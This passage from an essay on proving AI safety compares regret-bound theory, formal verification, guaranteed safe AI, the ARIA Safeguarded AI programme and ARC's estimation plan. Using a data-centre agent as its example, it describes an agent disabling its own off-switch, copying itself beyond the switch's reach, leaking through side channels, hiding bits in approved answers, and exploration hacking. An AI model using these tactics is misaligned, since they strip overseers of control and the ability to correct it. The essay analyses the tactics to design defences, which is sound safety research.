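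The case most relevant to Byrnes's dispute with Kosoy concerns a key-agreement protocol called MQV, which included a step to block a known attack. Krawczyk's variant, HMQV, had a security proof that didn't seem to need the step, so he dropped it to save time. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the proof had flaws, and some versions of HMQV were open to the attack that the step had blocked. Krawczyk wrote to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* after Koblitz criticised his work there, and *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) invites readers to compare Koblitz's account with the HMQV paper. If Koblitz and Menezes are right, an AI designer should be slow to drop a precaution against a known failure mode just because a general theorem seems to make it unnecessary.

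### Programs with proofs

A second test, from software, is *seL4* (2009), in which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved the *functional correctness* of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. They wrote a specification of everything the kernel may do, then proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code never do anything else. During the proof, they found more than 140 bugs in the code.

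The theorem excludes classes of bugs that the specification never names. Suppose an attacker sends an overlong message, hoping the kernel will copy it past the end of its allotted space and overwrite other data. The specification defines what each request may change, and that data isn't included. If the code could overwrite it, it wouldn't match the specification and the proof would fail.

But a kernel can match its specification and still be insecure, because the specification might allow one program to interfere with another. The seL4 researchers therefore proved separately, in 2011, that a program can't change data without permission, and in 2013 that it can't read other programs' secrets. Suppose the specification lets the kernel hand out any free block of memory. Code that hands out an even-numbered block when a secret bit is 0 and an odd-numbered one when it is 1 obeys the specification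 but reveals the secret. The researchers had to remove such open choices from the specification before they could prove secrecy. An objective that gives two policies the same score leaves an AI a similar choice, and one of the two may involve tampering.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, worked correctly. A later proof covered the machine code itself. The secrecy proof still doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

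Researchers have also looked for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed or produced wrong code. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep data consistent across many computers: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi.

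| Study | Bugs found in the verified part | Bugs found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | No wrong-code bugs | 6 in the unverified front end, 2 from a gap in the formal description of the processor, and a few crashes |
| Fonseca and colleagues, three distributed systems | No errors in the protocols | 11 in the code connecting the verified part to the outside world, 3 in specifications, 2 in the verification tools |

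CompCert's result is impressive because the same tests found bugs in the corresponding parts of all the other compilers. By early 2011, after the developers had extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing had revealed no further wrong-code bugs in the newest version. The results for the distributed systems are mixed. Their 16 bugs could crash servers or return wrong results, and those in the verification tools could make a failed proof appear to have succeeded.

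Proofs in software have therefore worked well for the parts they cover, and the remaining bugs have mostly been at the boundary of what was proved. Cryptography's record is worse, probably because attackers deliberately search for weaknesses at that boundary, whereas Yang and colleagues tested with random programs. A capable AI with a harmful goal would be more like an attacker than a random program.

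### Harm outside the intended output channel

For an AI, one such edge is the boundary of its intended output channel. Kosoy uses the word *daemon* for a harmful agent that an AI simulates inside its own reasoning, perhaps while considering a malign hypothesis. A Cartesian daemon influences the world only through the AI's intended output, so a strong enough regret bound should protect against it. A *non-Cartesian* daemon influences the world by some other route, such as making the memory chips emit radio signals.

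A device can reveal secrets through *side channels*, such as how long it takes to run or how much power it uses. Formal models typically assume a limit on how much leaks, such as half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes point out that nobody can guarantee such a limit for a real device. They think it is hopeless to look for a formal model that covers all side channels, and recommend specific countermeasures instead. These countermeasures can conflict. For example, adding dummy steps to hide differences in timing can help an attacker who deliberately causes faults, because a fault that doesn't change the result reveals which steps are dummies.

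Containment has already failed. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents being tested in July had reached real systems outside the test.

Kosoy's theoretical solution for non-Cartesian daemons is to run the AI under homomorphic encryption and have a key holder decrypt only the intended output. Encrypted values look random without the key, so if a daemon tried to send a radio signal by writing a pattern into memory, the hardware would hold only noise. This guarantee also covers unnamed attacks, since it doesn't require a list of possible signals.

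Its two main assumptions are that the encryption resists even quantum computers and that the AI has no access to physical processes more powerful than a quantum computer. The designers must also keep the key well away from the AI's hardware.

The main drawback is the extra computing time. If encryption made a computation 10,000 times slower, an hour's work would take nearly 14 months. Kosoy recognises that this could leave a safe AI unable to compete with unsafe ones. She thinks developers might still be able to use encryption if there were a lot of spare computing power when the right algorithms appeared, or if a government or group of governments far outspent everybody else, but she doesn't count on either.

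Her alternative is to model the AI's software, hardware and immediate surroundings and prove two things: that nothing inside the AI can hack it, and that almost no information escapes by unintended routes. Eliminating the leak entirely is probably physically impossible, so someone would also have to show that a daemon with so little bandwidth can't do serious harm. Kosoy doesn't yet know what that argument would look like. The project would go well beyond the seL4 proof, which assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she also suggests randomising the exact code that runs each time, an easier measure against programs that might exploit a hardware flaw.

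Encryption does not prevent harm through the intended channel, such as commands that the AI is allowed to send to other computers. It also does not fully repair the theorem about delegating to a human advisor, which assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. A human advisor violates this assumption because she remembers which actions she took. Kosoy notes that the assumption might hold exactly only if the advisor were also a program inside the encrypted box.

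### Where the analogy breaks down

A cryptographer can choose a protocol simple enough to analyse. A security theorem about it then covers every attacker, but only for that protocol. In Kosoy's theorems, the AI takes the place of the protocol, and the unknown worlds and malign hypotheses take the place of the attackers. She doesn't have to list the worlds or hypotheses, but she does have to know the AI's algorithm well enough to prove something about it.

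Training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can read off the algorithm they encode. Kosoy can reply that people do write the training procedure, which is short, and that a regret bound could apply to the whole learner instead of the network it produces. This is a fair reply, and it is why she asks for theorems about learning, but few exist yet for deep learning.

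The assumptions behind AI safety proofs are also harder to check than those in cryptography. Cryptographers mostly assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and anyone can try to disprove that without causing harm. Koblitz and Menezes attribute confidence in elliptic-curve cryptography to three decades of work on possible attacks. Kosoy's theorems assume things about people and the world, such as that an advisor never enters a trap. So does Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to verify AI systems against a formal model of the world. Researchers can't test these assumptions by letting catastrophes happen. The designers of TLS published corrected versions several times, but there would be no chance to do that after an AI fell into a trap.

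Koblitz and Menezes also complain that some security proofs assume a disguised version of what they set out to prove. Kosoy's question-asking scheme comes close to this, because it assumes a limit on the weight of malign hypotheses, which is a large part of what someone worried about inner alignment would want her to prove. She tries to derive this limit from something simpler through her conjecture about agents with similar priors and evidence, which is the kind of progress Goldreich values in cryptography.

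Kosoy expects that making sure the theorem's assumptions hold in a real system will take a lot of engineering. At one extreme, engineers would formally verify the finished code. At the other, the system would be only loosely based on the theory, and its designers would argue convincingly that the differences don't matter. Bluetooth's record counts against relying on such an argument, because the protocol that Lindell proved secure differed from the one in people's devices by a single coordinate.

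## What does each approach cost, and can the two be combined?

Proofs about AI would take a lot of work, as proofs about protocols and software do. The implicit and explicit approaches put that work in different places, as an invented design task shows.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a data centre. The agent assigns customers' jobs to machines and controls the cooling, making 2,000 decisions a day. An operator can shut the agent down with a control program, but that program runs on one of the machines the agent manages. The agent could therefore disable its own off-switch by giving that machine another job.

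| | Implicit approach | Explicit approach |
|---|---|---|
| What the team specifies | One objective that counts everything the company could lose, including control of the agent | A task score, plus a definition of a working switch and of each other harm to exclude |
| What it proves | A regret bound for the learning algorithm | That tampering never pays in the model, and that the real agent is close enough to the modelled one |
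| What it assumes | The objective is right, the true world is among the hypotheses, and there are no traps or a human can steer the agent around them | The definitions fit the real building, and the agent has learned them accurately |
| What performance it gives up | Poor or cautious work during a long learning period | Delays for approval, and work forgone to protect the switch |
| How an outsider can check | By reading the proof and judging the objective and prior as a whole | By checking each definition and pressing the switch in a drill |
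| What happens in an unforeseen failure | The bound limits it if it lowers the score enough | The proof excludes it only if it fits a definition |
| What happens if the specification is wrong | The agent pursues the wrong objective everywhere | One protection fails, and the others may hold |

The implicit team's agent needs a long time to learn. In the earlier example where average regret fell as $1/\sqrt T$, it took 10,000 runs to limit tampering to 2%. At one run a day, that is about 27 years. The agent could learn faster in a simulator, but then the team would have to show that the simulator matches the building.

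The explicit team has more work to do during daily operation. If the team uses Nayebi's design, its agent waits for approval whenever it can. At 30 seconds a decision, 2,000 approvals a day would take an operator almost 17 hours. The team could require approval only for risky decisions, but it would have to define "risky" and prove that the agent applies the definition correctly.

Whether a definition covers a failure nobody foresaw can depend on its wording. Suppose the agent discovers it can run a copy of itself in a customer's account, where the switch can't stop it. If the team defined a working switch as a running control program, the copy is allowed. If the definition requires everything the agent started to stop when someone presses the switch, the copy breaks the rule, even though nobody thought of copies. The implicit team has the same problem if its objective counts only completed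 jobs, because a hidden copy doesn't stop any jobs from finishing.

### The nearest strategy that nobody has forbidden

The standing objection to listing failures comes from Yudkowsky, who argues that a capable agent will find something harmful that isn't on the list. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent whose best plan is $X$ and a designer who adds a penalty to exclude it. The agent may then choose the plan most like $X$ that doesn't trigger the penalty.

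Suppose that in the data centre, reassigning the control machine scores 100, blocking the operator's network connection scores 99.9, and honest work scores 95. If the team penalises reassigning the machine, the agent blocks the connection. If the team also penalises blocking the connection, the agent might delay the shutdown message by a day. Honest work becomes the best choice only after the team has penalised every harmful plan that scores above 95.

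A list can therefore be 99% complete and give little protection. Suppose there are 100,000 possible plans, of which 1,000 are harmful and score higher than honest work, and the team has forbidden 990 of those. An agent that compares 100 different plans chosen at random has a 1% chance of finding at least one of the ten harmful plans still allowed. If it compares 10,000, the chance is 65%.

This argument is strong against adding penalties to an objective that favours harm, but weaker against explicit proofs that remove the agent's reason to tamper. Thornley's POST agent won't sacrifice anything to influence its shutdown button by any method, so there is no need to list the methods, though it may still use one that requires no sacrifice. The same objection applies to incomplete objectives, like the cleaning robot's.

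### How complete is a list of hazards?

Safety engineers also work from lists that they can't prove complete, but they can estimate how much is missing. One method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose two teams separately list the data centre's hazards. One finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 50 in total, and the two teams together have missed four. If the lists had just 12 hazards in common, the estimate would be 100, with 42 missing. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everybody to imagine, and those are the hazards that most worry AI safety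 researchers.

Even a complete list of possible failures can give the wrong probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses fault trees, which engineers use to work out how component failures combine. If two safety devices each fail one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if a tenth of each device's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 10,000. An agent with a reason to disable both devices would be such a cause.

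The same paper reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. This supports general theory over testing alone. Still, the comparison is limited because an agent chooses its own actions, while a bridge has no control over its loads.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of designs with three parts *guaranteed safe AI*. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

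One of the paper's examples is an AI that manages a computing centre. Its specification covers business agreements, legal limits on computing power, and security against breaches. Its world model describes how the centre separates customers, allocates resources and secures its hardware. The specification doesn't cover the AI's own off-switch, so the designers would have to add it. Elsewhere, the paper lists hardware with a provable remote kill-switch among the easier early targets.

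This approach needs an explicit specification of what must not happen, but nobody has to list the ways it could happen, because the proof covers every route to a forbidden outcome that exists in the world model. The proof also doesn't depend on how the AI was trained, because the verifier can check each proposed action before the AI takes it. This avoids Byrnes's Lemma 1, since nobody has to prove that the AI has the right goals. But somebody has to model the world well enough to predict what those actions will do.

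Designers can choose how much of the specification to write explicitly. The paper ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are level 3. A level 7 specification would have to be as comprehensive as the objective Kosoy needs, and nobody knows how to write one.

The paper includes a simple formula for errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier has proved that a policy is safe for $n$ steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ on each step. Then

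$$\Pr(\text{the policy is safe in reality})\ge(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If each step is a minute and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 52 million minutes.

Nora Ammann, a co-author, suggests a way to rely on shorter predictions in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI runs the system while it stays in a recoverable region, the set of states from which a simpler backup controller could return the system to safety. The verifier checks about two steps ahead, and the backup takes over if the AI would otherwise leave that region. In the data centre, the region might be the states where the backup can still cool the building and shut down the agent. This keeps the AI out of traps without anyone having to describe each one, but someone must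 prove that the backup can recover from every state in the region.

### What the critics say

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. He also thinks that nobody can collect enough data about the starting conditions of a complicated physical system.

Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is enough to prove that equipment rated for 60 degrees won't overheat, even if nobody knows the exact starting temperature. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with new data and switch to the backup if they don't match.

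Models of this kind make the system more cautious. Ammann proposes showing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds is much less hopeful about biological proposals, and says that one of them would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

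The guarantee depends on the model, so a monitor is needed to check whether the model still fits. The monitor helps only if it detects the error before the harm becomes irreversible. A commenter on Ammann's post likes the idea of a monitor but unfairly says it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The commenter also calls it "risible" to claim that people will be able to verify any non-trivial safety property.

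In another comment, a reader asks how anyone could model human psychology in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest assuming that a person might do any of a set of things, and proving safety for all of them. The data-centre team could use this to show that the switch works whenever the operator presses it, but it would be much harder to show that the agent never persuades her not to press it. If the model lets her do anything at any time, it can't show whether the agent influenced her. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and thinks it suits electricity grids and supply chains better.

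An AI could also hide messages in approved answers. If 1,024 schedules are equally good, the agent can encode 10 bits by choosing one of them, or 20,000 bits over 2,000 decisions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that an answer is the *only* correct one, so the AI can either give it or decline. The data-centre team could number the schedules and accept only the lowest-numbered one among the best. The seL4 researchers had to close a similar gap before they could prove secrecy.

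### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme that ARIA, a British government research agency, began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

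The programme has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI into tools for writing and checking proofs.

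ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get an equally powerful AI without one. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

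Ammann, who took over as director, describes the new plan in a May 2026 document, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

These changes mean that the programme has put off its main test on physical systems, while its current projects are in software, where proofs already have a good record. They don't show that guaranteed safe AI is technically impossible. For the data centre, the new tools might help verify the control program behind the off-switch. That would protect the switch against some attacks but wouldn't prove that the agent is safe.

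Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks verified tools offered as a replacement for generally capable AI couldn't compete with it. Ammann herself says the benefit of using AI in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. She expects people to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over more of the proving.

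### Where a good average is enough

The data-centre team could also divide the agent's decisions by how much harm they can do. In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed working first on *low-stakes* alignment. A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average performance over the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. In such situations, a good objective and a regret bound are enough, because training can correct mistakes before they add up to a disaster.

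Suppose the company retrains the agent every week, after 14,000 decisions, and putting a job on the wrong machine wastes at most £5. If every decision that week is wrong, the company loses up to £70,000. It has to consider this worst case because an agent that usually gets 1% of decisions wrong might suddenly get them all wrong. If the company can afford the loss, it can leave these decisions to the implicit approach.

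Reassigning the control machine is different because a single such decision could prevent the company from ever retraining the agent, and a good average doesn't protect against that. The team must identify decisions like this and deal with them explicitly. Here the easiest solution may be to move the control program to a machine that the agent can't reach. That removes one way to reach the switch, though the agent could still try to influence the operator.

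UK AISI combined the approaches in a similar way in its 2025 sketch of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Developers train the AI through debate, in which one AI points out flaws in another's answers and a judge decides who is right.

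Most of this argument is implicit. If the AI has become good at debate and winning requires honesty, then it is mostly honest, and nobody has to list the lies it might tell. The company keeps training the AI while it is in use so that it stays honest, and uses it only where a few errors would do little harm.

One failure mode, *exploration hacking*, still has to be ruled out by name. This is when a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose a model would make an honest argument in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 debates, there is a 90% chance that it never makes one and so is never rewarded for it. Its score might level off, and the developers might think it had learned to debate as well as it could.

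Developers can't detect this problem from the score, because they don't know what score the missing behaviour would have earned. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the model has explored enough. Orseau and Armstrong could assume that their agents kept trying every action, but a capable model may have its own reasons for what it tries. In this case Byrnes is partly right, because proving good performance requires an argument about a specific way the learner could subvert its training.

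### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Debate and retraining both depend on observable behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure even if the model has never failed in a test. An ARC researcher describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the organisation.

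The plan is to record the structure that develops in a network during training. An estimator would use this record, the network's weights and a description of its likely inputs to calculate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower that estimate.

He illustrates the method by estimating an average over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Each number has a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with a value of +1 and 480 with −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04, assuming the unchecked numbers are similar. ARC's sort of estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts only for the numbers checked, so it divides 40 by $2^{30}$ and gives about 0.00000004.

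A deceptive model might behave well on every input people test, so ARC doesn't want to assume that it will behave the same way on other inputs. So far, its researchers have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling. But this result holds on average over networks with random weights, and a trained network has structure that could make the estimate wrong.

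The researcher says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it to correct an estimate, and that it has spent very little time on realistic inputs. He thinks the most neglected part of the plan is the question of what the AI should be aligned to.

The explicit part is choosing what to estimate, which for the data-centre team might be the probability that the agent keeps running after someone presses the switch. The rest is implicit, because the estimator would have to account for every way this could happen, including ways nobody had listed. The estimator wouldn't need a theory of the agent's goals, but its result wouldn't be a proof, because ARC's estimates rely on assumptions that may be false.

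Training against the estimate could bring back the problem of the nearest unforbidden strategy. Suppose training could produce any of 1,010 networks that do the job well, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. An estimator that detects 99% of the dangerous ones passes the other ten, along with the ten safe ones. If training is equally likely to settle on any network that passes, it produces a dangerous one half the time. ARC therefore aims for an estimator that stays accurate even when training selects for networks it misjudges.
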